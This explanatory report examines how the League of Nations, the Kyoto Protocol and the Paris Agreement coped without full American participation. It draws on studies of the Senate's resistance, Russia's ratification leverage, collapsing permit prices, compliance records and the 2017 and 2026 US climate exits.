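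Maiolo and Robson reject the favourable view. To get its loan, Austria had to cut food subsidies and pensions, shrink its civil service and accept foreign supervision of its budget. They argue that calling such terms "technical" removed highly political choices from public debate, to the benefit of the war's victors. Their criticism is a useful warning against treating technical work as harmless. It also confirms that the League could exercise real power without the United States as a member, as long as American banks were willing to lend.

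When war came, some of the League's staff moved to the United States. The economists went to Princeton, New Jersey, where they helped plan the post-war institutions. Two drug-control boards kept working, partly from temporary offices in Washington. According to the UN's drugs office, this allowed the United Nations to take over narcotics control "as a going concern" (UNODC, 1964).

The League's membership shrank over the same period. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2024) reports a peak of 58 members, with 23 remaining when the League dissolved in April 1946. The lower figure probably leaves out many countries that had never formally withdrawn. The State Department's membership list shows no departure date for 45 members, although several of them, including the Baltic states, had lost their independence. Germany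 and Italy left after Japan, as did about a dozen smaller countries, mostly in Latin America.

The League handed its buildings, assets and archives to the United Nations. The World Health Organization grew out of its health body, and UNESCO out of its committee on intellectual cooperation. The UN's Economic and Social Council took over from its economists, and the International Labour Organization, which the United States had joined in 1934, continued under its own name. The historian David Ekbladh describes governments taking the parts of the League they needed, some of which went into the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (Tufts Now, *A new book argues that our knowledge-based world was built on foundations*, 2023). The UN's founders played down the connection. Jackson and O'Malley say in *The Institution of International Order* (2019) that they did not want the new organisation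 tarnished by its "failed" predecessor.

The survival of this work is weaker evidence of resilience without the United States than it first appears. Technical cooperation was easier to sustain because it required much less of governments than confronting Japan or Italy. It also had American money and staff throughout, so its survival does not show how the same bodies would have fared without them.

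### Would membership have changed the outcome?

Historians who stress the American absence usually also point to American policy outside the League. For Tooze, the defining feature of the period was the "absent presence" of American power. The Allies owed the United States more than ten billion dollars in war debts, and it insisted on full repayment while raising tariffs. It also reacted angrily to the Geneva Protocol of 1924, a plan to strengthen the League with compulsory arbitration and automatic sanctions. France had given up its designs on the Rhineland in 1919 in exchange for British and American security pacts that never took effect. On this view, American decisions helped cause the French insecurity and British caution that other historians blame for the League's failure.

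Britain and France still had choices. Ristuccia blames the League's failure over Ethiopia largely on their ambiguity. They wanted to preserve the League and also keep Mussolini as an ally against Hitler, and they lost both. They could have closed the Suez Canal to Italian ships without any American cooperation on oil. The British Admiralty believed this would force Italy to give in, but both governments ruled it out because they feared war. Ristuccia also believes they could have persuaded Washington to cooperate on oil, though he presents this as a personal opinion.

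The unanimity rule did less damage than one might expect. Japan's opposition blocked a Council resolution in October 1931, but under Article 15 a party to a dispute could not veto a finding against itself. The League made such findings against Japan in 1933 and Italy in 1935. A more basic weakness was that the League could not enforce its findings itself. The political scientist John Ikenberry, as summarised in Quillette (2025), criticises its reliance on "public opinion and moral suasion". Zara Steiner's *The Lights that Failed* (2005) likewise treats the League as an addition to great-power politics that could never replace it.

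In an interview with Shenk in *Booked*, Pedersen says the American decision to stay out harmed the League, but that the League was also too partial, and too closely tied to the victors and their empires, to manage the settlement of 1919. The disarmament conference that opened in 1932 supports her second point. The United States took part, and joined Britain, France, Italy and Germany in a declaration on Germany's claim to equal rights. Hitler still withdrew Germany from both the conference and the League in October 1933, complaining that the heavily armed states would not disarm.

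Maiolo and Robson even call American non-membership "hardly a gap at all", because Americans were deeply involved in the League's technical work and in parallel efforts such as naval arms control. Their argument is convincing for finance and for the 1920s, but not for the winter of 1935–36, when League governments were trying to guess what Congress would do about oil.

Even as a member, the United States might have left them guessing. As Thompson points out, few Americans between the wars thought that events outside the western hemisphere seriously affected their security or prosperity, and Congress was hostile to any commitment that carried a risk of war. A seat on the Council would have given American supporters of an embargo a better argument, and Mussolini more reason to worry. But the only version of the treaty that came close to passing the Senate disclaimed any duty to impose economic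 penalties in another country's defence. Under Lodge's terms, Congress would still have decided whether to restrict oil, and in February 1936 it chose not to.

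## How did the Kyoto Protocol survive the American refusal, and what did it lose?

The Kyoto Protocol was the first treaty to set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Governments adopted it in December 1997, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, before most industrialised countries had ratified it. It still took effect in February 2005, and every country still bound by a limit at the end of the first commitment period complied. But the remaining governments had to weaken the treaty to save it. By the end of 2012, Canada had left, and Japan and Russia had refused new limits.

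### Limits and permits

The Protocol limited the emissions of 38 industrialised and formerly communist countries from 2008 to 2012, relative to a base year, usually 1990. On average they had to cut emissions by about 5%. The European Union accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits.

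Each country's limit was divided into permits, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another gas. A country that emitted less than its limit could sell its spare permits to one that emitted more. Countries could also earn credits by paying for projects that cut emissions elsewhere, including in developing countries through the Clean Development Mechanism. These rules were meant to let cuts happen wherever they cost least.

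The limits for Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours made this harder. Their emissions had fallen steeply when their economies collapsed after 1990, so they had far more permits than they were likely to need. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because a buyer could emit more while the seller did nothing to emit less. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-Post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, write that the negotiators knew about the surplus in 1997 and expected the United States to buy much of it.

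The United States did much to shape this design. It already used permit trading to reduce acid rain at home, and in October 1997 the Clinton administration endorsed an international version. The administration also proposed that industrialised countries return to their 1990 emissions by 2008–2012. European governments wanted a 15% cut by 2010 and had hoped for more from Washington, according to the law textbook chapter *The Kyoto Protocol* by Wold, Hunter and Powers (2013). At Kyoto two months later, American negotiators accepted a deeper cut than they had proposed, in a treaty that allowed trading.

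### The Senate's condition

The Senate had already stated its objections in July 1997, when it passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to none, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, and any that set new limits for industrialised countries without "new specific scheduled commitments" from developing countries in the same period.

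The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate. The rules of the negotiation also made the second condition impossible to meet. In Berlin in 1995, the parties to the climate convention, including the United States, had agreed that the coming talks would not introduce new commitments for developing countries. In October 1997, according to a Wisconsin Legislature resolution that quotes the pledge, President Clinton promised not to accept binding obligations unless important developing countries took part. The United States signed the Protocol in 1998, but Clinton never submitted it to the Senate.

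Bush cited the cost to the American economy as a reason for rejecting the Protocol. American emissions had grown since 1990, so a 7% cut from the 1990 level meant emitting 25–30% less in 2010 than forecasters expected. Böhringer and Vogt, in *The Dismantling of a Breakthrough*, estimate that complying would have cost each American about $49 a year, even on the easier terms that governments agreed later in 2001. They infer that voters would not have paid this much, mainly from opinion polls and a Swiss survey in which people were willing to pay about $17. A Swiss survey is weak evidence about Americans, but the Senate's vote supports their view that the Protocol had little chance of ratification even under a Democratic president.

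### How Russia came to hold a veto

The Protocol would take effect once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Small countries alone could meet the first condition. The second was meant to keep the treaty from starting without the main emitters, but no single country was large enough to block it. The United States produced 36.1% of those emissions, so the other industrialised countries could still meet the threshold with their 63.9%.

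That left a margin of only 8.9 percentage points. Any country or group with a larger share could now block the treaty, and Russia had 17.4%, as Löschel and Zhang (2002) point out in *The Economic and Environmental Implications of the US Repudiation*. The table uses the official shares printed in UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol*.

| Countries that do not ratify | Largest share the others can reach | Can the treaty take effect? |
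|---|---:|---|
| Russia | 82.6% | Yes |
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.4% | Yes, barely |
| United States, Japan and Canada | 52.1% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

After the American refusal, Japan was within half a percentage point of being able to veto the protocol alone, and it could do so with either Canada or Australia. The refusal therefore gave bargaining power to the governments that had most often sided with Washington in the negotiations.

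Japan and Canada ratified in 2002. By 2003 the ratifying countries accounted for 43.9% of the 1990 emissions, according to *Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003), and needed another 11.1 points. Only Russia or the United States could supply them. Australia, with 2.1%, had followed the United States in refusing to ratify and did not join until 2007.

Russia was slow to ratify the Protocol. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said publicly that the deal would help the Protocol. Russia ratified it that November, and the treaty took effect 90 days later.

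### Concessions at Bonn and Marrakesh

Before the American refusal, governments had failed to agree on how the Protocol would work, and their conference in The Hague in November 2000 broke down largely over forests and emissions trading. Growing forests and some farmland absorb carbon dioxide, and the United States wanted generous credit for this. The Europeans wanted strict limits, because a country could claim credit for trees that would have grown anyway. The National Interest's *Bonn Voyage* notes that these natural stores of carbon grow and shrink for many reasons besides human activity, which makes fair credits very hard to calculate. The European Union also wanted countries to make at least half of their cuts at home, while the United States wanted unrestricted trading.

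In Bonn in July 2001, the European Union conceded both points. The agreement required only that domestic action be "a significant element" of each country's effort, and it set no numerical limit on trading. It also gave each country its own ceiling for credits from managing forests. Almost every other government considered the ceilings settled, but Russia reopened the issue in Marrakesh in November. It got its own raised from 17.63 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year.

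Löschel and Zhang calculate that the credits reduced Japan's 6% cut to 1.1% and turned Canada's 6% cut into permission to emit 5.2% more than in 1990. They find that the average cut for all the industrialised countries except the United States fell from 4.3% to 0.9%.

The European Union had refused the United States similar terms a few months earlier. Böhringer and Vogt attribute the change to the new vetoes and to the Union's wish to lead on climate policy. They add that this leadership was fairly cheap, since in their model meeting the original limits without trading would have cost $23 a year per European, compared with $162 per Canadian. *The evolution of a climate regime* (Babiker, Jacoby and colleagues, 2002) lists the American exit among the key factors in the breakthrough at Bonn and Marrakesh. The refusal helped the remaining governments reach agreement, but largely on terms Washington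 had wanted.

### The missing buyer

The refusal also disrupted the market for permits. The United States had the largest gap between its projected emissions and its limit, so economists had expected it to be the main buyer. Löschel and Zhang model how supply and demand changed when the United States dropped out. They count in tonnes of carbon (one tonne corresponds to about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide) and include the forest credits.

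| Year 2010, millions of tonnes of carbon | With the United States | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reductions needed by countries above their limits | 812 | 298 |
| Surplus permits in the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | 352 | 352 |
| Reductions still needed after buying the whole surplus | 460 | 0 |
| Permit price per tonne of carbon | $41 | $0 |

With the United States in the treaty, buyers would have used up the surplus allowances and still had to pay for real cuts. The American refusal left a surplus 54 million tonnes larger than total demand. In a competitive market, the price of allowances would therefore fall to zero, and nobody would need to cut emissions.

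The sellers had reason to prevent this. Löschel and Zhang estimate that if Russia, Ukraine and Eastern Europe restricted their sales as a cartel, they would sell only 126 million tonnes, at $66 a tonne. The buyers would then have to cut the other 172 million tonnes at home, well under half of the 460 million tonnes expected with the United States.

The American refusal therefore gave Russia more bargaining power but less reason to join the treaty. Russia stood to gain mainly by selling emissions permits, and the United States would have been the largest buyer. Even the extra forest credits were of doubtful value to Russia, which already had more permits than it could use.

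Economists agreed that the permit price would fall but disagreed about how far. Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002), in *Back to Kyoto?*, collected estimates ranging from about 35% to 88.5% before counting forest credits. The largest was Christoph Böhringer's, and when his model included forest credits, the price fell to zero. Böhringer (2002), in *Climate Politics from Kyoto to Bonn*, concluded that the American exit and the Bonn terms together left emissions where they would have been without a treaty.

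*Economic consequences of the US withdrawal from the Kyoto/Bonn Protocol* (Buchner, Carraro and Cersosimo, 2002) reports the smallest fall in the permit price, using a model that includes research and development. When permits become cheaper, firms have less reason to invest in saving energy. They then emit more and need more permits, which partly restores the price. In this model, industrialised countries' combined reduction from their expected emissions fell from 13.1% to 6.6%, compared with a fall from 5.8% to 0.5% in Böhringer's.

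Böhringer and Vogt also estimated how much of the loss was due to the refusal and how much to the concessions, assuming that Russia and its neighbours restrict sales to raise the price. The figures are reductions in global emissions in 2010, compared with having no treaty.

| Terms of the treaty | With the United States | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original limits, no trading | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Forest credits and unrestricted trading | 4.4% | 0.7% |

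The second row is the more realistic comparison because Washington had always insisted on emissions trading. In that comparison, the American refusal removed more than four-fifths of the treaty's effect. The concessions also weakened the treaty a lot, but the United States had asked for similar ones, so its participation would probably not have preserved the original limits.

Buchner, Carraro and colleagues tested a plan to bring the United States back into Kyoto, in which Europe, Japan and the former Soviet Union would share research with it only if it accepted its emission limit. For this to work, every member had to gain from the wider deal, the United States had to lose more by staying out than it saved, and the others had to be willing to exclude it. The last condition is a problem because countries that cut off a leading research partner also hurt themselves. The results did not support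 the plan, and the researchers turned instead to cooperation on technology without emission limits.

### Did the Protocol reduce emissions?

On paper, the first period was a complete success. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examined the final figures for the 36 countries that took part fully and found that all of them complied. Nine, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted more than their limits and made up the difference with permits and credits from abroad.

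The group could hardly have missed its target. Its emissions averaged 24% below the base year, and the combined target was a 4% cut. Most of that drop had happened in the formerly communist countries before 1997. This earlier drop came to 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, nearly as much as the 2.4 billion by which the group beat its target. The group also no longer included Canada, which would have had to buy a great many permits to comply.

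The other members did roughly what they had promised. Morel and Shishlov recalculated the combined target as if governments had cancelled the communist-era surplus in 1997. The members would then have missed the target by only 32 million tonnes a year, a gap that forest credits could have filled.

By their figures, the American absence also looks less damaging than it did in 2001. If the United States and Canada had taken part with their actual emissions, the group would still have met its combined target with about 1.4 billion tonnes a year to spare. The two countries would have had to buy permits, but nobody would have needed to cut further. Economic modellers had assumed steady growth in Western emissions and could not have foreseen the financial crisis, which helped to reduce developed countries' emissions by 1.5 billion tonnes a year between 2007 and 2009. American participation would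 have mattered more if the original limits had been tighter.

Emissions might have fallen without the treaty, so compliance alone does not show how much difference it made. Michael Grubb, a professor of energy and climate policy at University College London, argues that it made a good deal. Emissions in the European Union and Japan during the first period were at least 20% below the central forecasts made after the 1997 agreement, and compliance cost the Union less than 0.1% of GDP. But the crisis accounts for some of that gap, and the low cost could also mean that the limits were loose.

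*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012), one of two statistical studies that try to isolate the treaty's effect, compared 40 countries with and without limits from 1995 to 2007. Countries that accept climate limits may differ from others in ways that also affect emissions, so the study used membership of the International Criminal Court, which should have no direct effect on emissions, as a sign of willingness to join treaties. It found that a Kyoto limit reduced emissions inside a country by about 7%, but did not reduce the emissions caused by everything the country consumed, because imports made up the difference. On this evidence, Kyoto moved some pollution abroad and had at best no effect on the world total.

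Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, estimated what members' emissions would have been without the treaty by comparison with countries that had no limits. Maamoun also found a reduction of about 7% and considers it a hidden success. The two studies find similar reductions in domestic emissions, but only Aichele and Felbermayr count emissions from producing imported goods. Their data end just before the first commitment period began, so they may have missed later effects in either direction.

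A reduction of about 7% in the member countries is therefore plausible, but a global reduction is much less certain. The 36 countries produced 24% of the world's emissions in 2010. Even if no emissions had moved abroad, a cut of that size would have lowered the world total by less than 2%.

### The second period

The treaty's limits expired at the end of 2012, and most of the large members outside Europe did not want new ones. Japan, the host of the original conference, announced in 2010 that it would not accept another limit under the Protocol. Russia took the same position. Japan, Russia and New Zealand all remained parties to the treaty, but without any obligation to limit their emissions after 2012.

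Canada, the only country to have withdrawn from the Protocol, gave notice in December 2011. Its emissions were well above its limit, and its environment minister estimated that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The one-year notice period ended two weeks before the first commitment period did, so Canada never had to buy permits to cover the excess.

These governments objected that the treaty covered too little of the problem because it left out the United States and placed no limits on China. The American refusal was therefore only part of the reason for the decline. Developing countries' emissions were growing quickly, as the Byrd–Hagel resolution had warned, and American ratification would not have placed a limit on China. The refusal probably did the most harm in Canada, whose firms competed with American companies not subject to the treaty's limits.

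In Doha in 2012, the remaining governments agreed on a second period of emissions limits, from 2013 to 2020. Thirty-seven countries accepted limits, all but a few of them in Europe. But the Doha Amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the Protocol's parties, which it still lacked in December 2019. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The European Union and several others applied their limits in the meantime, but the amendment did not legally bind any country until that day.

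As a treaty, Kyoto survived the American refusal for about a decade. It took effect, developed detailed rules and completed one full commitment period, but it could not keep its larger members for a second. Its enforcement was also weak. Canada could avoid the consequences of missing its emissions limit by withdrawing, and Morel and Shishlov call the treaty's binding nature "rather limited and virtual in practice".

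### What Kyoto left behind

The protocol's surplus permits became a burden. In 2019, countries still held 14.1 billion of them from the first period, according to *Empty Targets* (2019) by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. The Doha Amendment restricted their use until 2020 but did not cancel them. Several governments wanted to count them towards the targets they had chosen for themselves under the Paris Agreement. Carbon Market Watch warned that this would endanger the new agreement's goals.

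The rules for measuring emissions were more useful. Governments had to report their emissions in a common format and accept outside review. Morel and Shishlov regard this as essential to trust between countries. In the 2001 version of his study, Böhringer suggested that even a symbolic treaty might make later commitments easier. Kyoto's reporting rules are the best evidence for that, though its emissions limits had no such effect on Canada or Japan.

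The most important legacy is the European Union's carbon market. The European Commission proposed it in October 2001, between the Bonn and Marrakesh conferences. It requires power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. Löschel and Zhang report that the proposal applied to an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 major polluters, which would produce about 46% of the Union's carbon dioxide emissions in 2010. European companies soon also accounted for most trade in Kyoto permits and credits.

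The European carbon market rested on European law, so it could begin in January 2005, a few weeks before the Protocol took effect, and continue after the Protocol's first commitment period ended. The Europeans might have built it without Kyoto, but the treaty gave them national limits to meet and a permit system to connect to. They had resisted American demands for unrestricted emissions trading for years, but they became the main users of the method, which the United States had pioneered. Several American states later set up their own carbon markets.

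## Did other countries follow the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2017?

No other government left the Paris Agreement after President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would withdraw. The United States formally left on 4 November 2020 and rejoined under President Biden on 19 February 2021. But staying was easy for other governments because the agreement requires so little of its members. They could remain members and still promise less, pay less or cut emissions less than they would have with American support.

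### A treaty that did not need the Senate

After Kyoto, President Obama wanted a climate agreement that would not need a Senate vote. It could be an executive agreement if its duties were procedural and repeated those in the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had already approved. Milkoreit, in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2019), traces how this requirement ruled out binding emission limits and binding promises of money. American negotiators therefore proposed that each country set its own target and let others review its progress, an arrangement known as pledge and review.

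Governments rejected this idea at the Copenhagen conference in 2009. Obama had settled a draft privately with China, India, Brazil and South Africa after midnight, and many of the countries left out resented the secrecy. Developing countries also objected that the draft released rich countries from their heavier obligations. After Kyoto, few delegates trusted American promises. Obama kept pursuing the same design and in 2014 made a joint climate announcement with China. In Paris the following year, the European Union gave up its demand for binding targets. Other scholars credit the outcome more to skilful chairing and European diplomacy, but those factors better explain why the talks succeeded than why the treaty took the form it did.

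Under the Paris Agreement, each party is legally required to submit a national target every five years, and each new target should go further than the last. Parties must also report their progress and accept a review, but they have no legal duty to meet their targets. The committee that oversees compliance can offer help but cannot punish anyone. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the difference in the next period.

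The same design made the agreement easy for the United States to leave, because Trump could withdraw without the Senate and a later president could return 30 days after giving notice. It also removed other countries' main reason to leave. Canada withdrew from Kyoto to avoid breaking a binding limit, but a government that dislikes its Paris target can simply miss it. Pickering, McGee and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of the US retreat from the Paris Agreement*, therefore expected reluctant countries to stay in and do less.

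### What other governments did

A wave of exits was at least conceivable. Pickering and colleagues cite a count in which only 3.5% of multilateral treaties had any member withdraw between 1945 and 2004, but those treaties lost eight members on average. Days before Trump's inauguration, Chinese President Xi Jinping urged all signatories to stick to the agreement, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. After Trump announced the US withdrawal in June, the European Union, China and India confirmed that they would stay.

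Indonesia and Saudi Arabia were reportedly reconsidering the Paris Agreement before the G20 summit in Hamburg in July 2017. At the summit, both joined the 17 other members besides the United States in declaring the agreement "irreversible". In September, the European Union, Canada and China convened climate ministers in Montreal to shore up support for it.

Two large emitters, Turkey and Russia, had not yet ratified the agreement. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said Turkey might not ratify it, citing the loss of American climate finance as a main reason. Russia had much less bargaining power than it had under the Kyoto Protocol, because the Paris Agreement was already in force. Russia joined in 2019 and Turkey in 2021.

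The most serious threat to leave came from Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro, who became president in 2019. Heinkelmann-Wild, whose research draws on more than 50 interviews with officials, credits the European Union with using its trade power to keep Brazil in. He also describes close European cooperation with China, the largest emitter. Because Bolsonaro never carried out the threat, it is hard to know how much European pressure restrained him.

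The United States also did less to build an alternative than it had after Kyoto. President George W. Bush's administration set up the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, a small group that relied on voluntary pledges. The partnership eventually faded, but Pickering and colleagues argue that it damaged the legitimacy of the UN talks while it lasted. Trump spoke in 2017 of negotiating an "entirely new transaction" on climate, but no rival agreement followed.

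### Ambition, money and emissions

In an interview with Louis, Heinkelmann-Wild calls the agreement resilient because the other members kept their commitments and even raised their targets. In 2017, however, European officials declined to raise the EU's target to make up for American inaction. Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised that India would go "above and beyond" the agreement, but analysts had expected India and China to beat their targets even before Trump's announcement.

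In December 2020, the European Union raised its 2030 target from a 40% cut in emissions to at least 55%. The Paris Agreement's timetable called for governments to confirm or revise their targets that year, so the increase is good evidence that the process still worked but weak evidence that Europe was compensating for the United States. Under the Kyoto Protocol, no member had raised its target after the United States refused to ratify.

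The loss of climate funding was easier to see. Obama had pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, and delivered $1 billion before leaving office. Trump withheld the other $2 billion. Biden resumed payments, but Heinkelmann-Wild notes that the gaps the United States left in climate funds never fully closed. In 2025 the second Trump administration rescinded $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, according to Esty and Miskho in *America's Withdrawal (Again) from the Paris Agreement*.

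Many developing countries made part of their Paris targets conditional on foreign money, so a funding gap can reduce emission cuts even if no country leaves. The Kyoto Protocol did not have this weakness because it limited only the emissions of industrialised and formerly communist countries.

Trump began to dismantle Obama's domestic climate policies at about the same time as he announced the exit, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Obama's target was to cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, but forecasters expected them to stay roughly flat under Trump. *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement* argued that US emissions were unlikely to rise even without new federal policies, and that other countries' targets rested mainly on their domestic interests. Many American states, cities and companies also promised to keep to the agreement, through coalitions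 such as "We Are Still In" and the US Climate Alliance.

The direct damage was also likely to be smaller than it had been under Kyoto. The American share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions fell from 22% in 1997 to 14% in 2015, while China's rose from 14% to 28%. Renewable energy had become much cheaper, so governments had reasons to cut emissions whatever the United States did. But Pickering and colleagues argue that the absence of any large emitter had become more harmful in one respect, because the world had less time left to cut emissions.

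### A model of imitation

An early estimate put the direct effect of the exit at 9–13% of planned emission reductions, but it ignored how other countries would react. Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (2020), built a computer model to study those reactions. It simulates 162 actors, with the European Union as one of them, which set new targets every five years. In simplified form, each actor follows this rule:

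New target = initial willingness + *r* × (others' credible promises + others' past cuts) ÷ 2

A country's initial willingness comes from its first Paris target. The term *r*, for reciprocity, lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, a country adds half a percentage point to its own cuts when it believes others are doing one point more. Larger emitters count for more. A country's promises have no credibility at first and gain it as reviews confirm that the country has kept them.

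Sælen and colleagues modelled one world in which the United States stayed and two in which it left. American cuts started four years late after one presidential term and ten years late after two consecutive terms. In both cases the next president rejoined immediately and returned to Obama's level of ambition. They ran the model about a million times with different values for reciprocity, compliance and trust in the reviews. Few of the runs kept emissions low enough to limit warming to 2°C, even on the most generous estimate of how much the world could still emit.

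| American absence | Runs within the 2°C limit if countries never weaken targets | Runs within the limit if they may weaken them |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.64% | 0.47% |
| One term | 0.33% | 0.23% |
| Two terms | 0.12% | 0.08% |

One term of US absence roughly halved the number of successful runs. To make up for it, other countries would have to cut their emissions by at least an extra one percent of 2020 levels in every five-year period.

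The results depend heavily on how strongly countries respond to one another's climate efforts. If they don't respond at all, the American absence affects little beyond American emissions. If they respond very strongly, a two-term absence delays the end of global emissions by about a decade. In one fairly optimistic case, the effect on other countries' emissions overtakes the effect on America's own around 2040. The agreement is most vulnerable to an American retreat in the cases where it otherwise works best, because countries that become more ambitious when others do also delay when others delay.

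The model cannot predict how likely any of these outcomes is, because nobody has measured *r*. The percentages in the table are shares of the runs, which the researchers could not weight by probability. The model also excludes negative values of *r*, which rules out some governments doing more because Washington did less. In the model, all the harm comes from the delay in American cuts and none from the legal act of leaving, so a president who stayed in the agreement but ignored the American target would do the same damage.

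### Do voters want to match other countries?

Surveys offer some evidence on whether the public wants its country's climate action to depend on what other countries do. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) analysed two international polls covering 26 countries in total. In a 2009 poll of the United States and twelve European countries, an average of 79% of people wanted to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less. A World Bank poll asked people in 16 countries what their government should do if the others reached a climate agreement and if they failed to. On average, 86% wanted action in either case, and 8% wanted to act only if others did.

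The World Bank may have encouraged generous answers by asking whether a country had a "responsibility" to act. But the other poll presented both views neutrally, and large majorities still favoured acting regardless.

Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans how the United States should respond to changes in other countries' use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large decrease. The average was 53 when other countries held steady, 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones. It did not fall when other countries burned more, which suggests that people want to follow others in cutting fossil fuel use but not in increasing it.

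If other countries' voters are similar, an American retreat would deprive them of encouragement to do more, but would seldom make them demand weaker policies. A list of withdrawals would not show that lost encouragement. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* offers some evidence for this. Its experiment in France, Germany and Britain in April 2019 found more support for a carbon tax when other countries would adopt one too. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (2023), Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger report experiments in ten major emitters, where a foreign government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy only if it was unconditional.

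Voters were more willing to retaliate in other ways. Tingley and Tomz described to respondents a country that had promised to use less fossil fuel and then used much more. Only 3% wanted the United States to burn more in return, but 37% wanted to cut off trade and 48% wanted public criticism. When the country had made its promise in a treaty, support rose to 51% for cutting off trade and 59% for public criticism. The European Union's approach to Brazil, which tied trade to climate commitments, fits this pattern.

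The respondents were unusually liberal, with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, though the main pattern held in both parties. The bigger problem is that governments often do less about climate change than their voters say they want. Industries may block policies, and leaders may hold back to win concessions from other countries. A survey can show that voters would not punish a government for staying in the Paris Agreement, but it cannot show how hard that government will work to meet its target.

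### Can criticism replace penalties?

Because the Paris Agreement has no penalties, it relies on governments' fear of criticism. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) tested this on 2,884 Americans in autumn 2018. All the participants read about a future in which the United States joined the agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25%. Tingley and Tomz randomly varied how much the government then did and whether many foreign countries said it should be ashamed.

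| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a government that kept its whole promise had an approval rating only nine points higher than one that kept a fifth of it. When foreign countries criticised only the government that fell short, the gap was about 30 points. A government that apologised and promised to do better recovered most of the lost approval, while defiance helped little.

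The results suggest that foreign criticism has most influence over members that stay and do too little, the group Pickering and colleagues worried about. Criticism had almost no effect on approval of a government that did nothing, because few Americans approved of that anyway. Foreign disapproval was therefore unlikely to add much to the domestic pressure on Trump. But the experiment tested only Americans, and it ensured that participants in one group read the criticism, which voters who pay little attention to foreign news might never hear.

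### Three and a half months outside

The United States remained a party to the agreement for 41 of the nearly 45 months between Trump's announcement that it would withdraw and its return under Biden. It was legally outside for 107 days. The exit took effect the day after the 2020 presidential election, and within days other governments knew that the winner had promised to rejoin. No government had to set its policy believing that the United States had left for good.

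The date from which researchers measure the US exit therefore matters. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*, observes that members deepened the agreement's provisions after the Trump administration ended its support. They adopted most of the detailed rules in 2018, when the United States was still a party and could take part in the negotiations. Some of its career diplomats had continued to work constructively at the 2017 conference, although they had little political room. This is evidence that the agreement could cope with a hostile US president, but it is much weaker evidence of how the agreement would function without the United States in the negotiations.

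In 2017, the political scientist Luke Kemp suggested that a reluctant United States might do less harm outside the agreement than inside, where it could obstruct decisions that need consensus. The first exit was too short for a fair comparison.

The period was also too short to show an effect on emissions. In the model, a country's target takes five to ten years to produce cuts, and the COVID-19 pandemic separately lowered emissions in 2020. The targets that governments revised in 2020 mostly cover the years up to 2030, and the United States left again in January 2026, before that period ended.

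## What is different about the second American climate exit?

The first exit kept the United States outside the Paris Agreement for 107 days, and for nearly all of that time other governments knew it would return. The second took effect on 27 January 2026. Even if the president inaugurated in January 2029 applies to rejoin on their first day in office, the country will have been outside for more than three years.

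The second exit also goes further. The United States is leaving the 1992 climate convention, which it stayed in during the first exit, and has stopped working with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In October 2025 it threatened governments that supported a climate rule for shipping, and it did nothing closely comparable during the first exit.

### From the Paris Agreement to the convention

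Trump ordered the exit from Paris on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The decision to leave the UN climate convention took another year. Scientific American traces that decision to his February 2025 order to review every treaty and international organisation. Trump made it public in a January 2026 memorandum that also ordered withdrawal from the IPCC. The Treasury then announced that the United States would leave the Green Climate Fund and give up its seat on the board.

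The government formally notified the United Nations on 27 February 2026 that it was leaving the convention, so American membership ends on 27 February 2027. The United States will then be the only UN member state outside the convention, according to Resources. It is already the only country to have left the Paris Agreement, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*.

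Leaving the convention changes little in the short run. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* quotes Paul Watkinson, a veteran French negotiator, who noted that the United States had already stopped paying, attending and reporting. The exit matters more for a future return, because only a party to the convention can join the Paris Agreement.

### Can a later president rejoin?

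International law makes it easy to rejoin the UN climate convention. A new president would send the UN a document accepting the convention, and the United States would be bound again after 90 days. Biden only had to send a similar document to rejoin the Paris Agreement in 2021, which took effect after 30 days. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate would have to approve the convention a second time.

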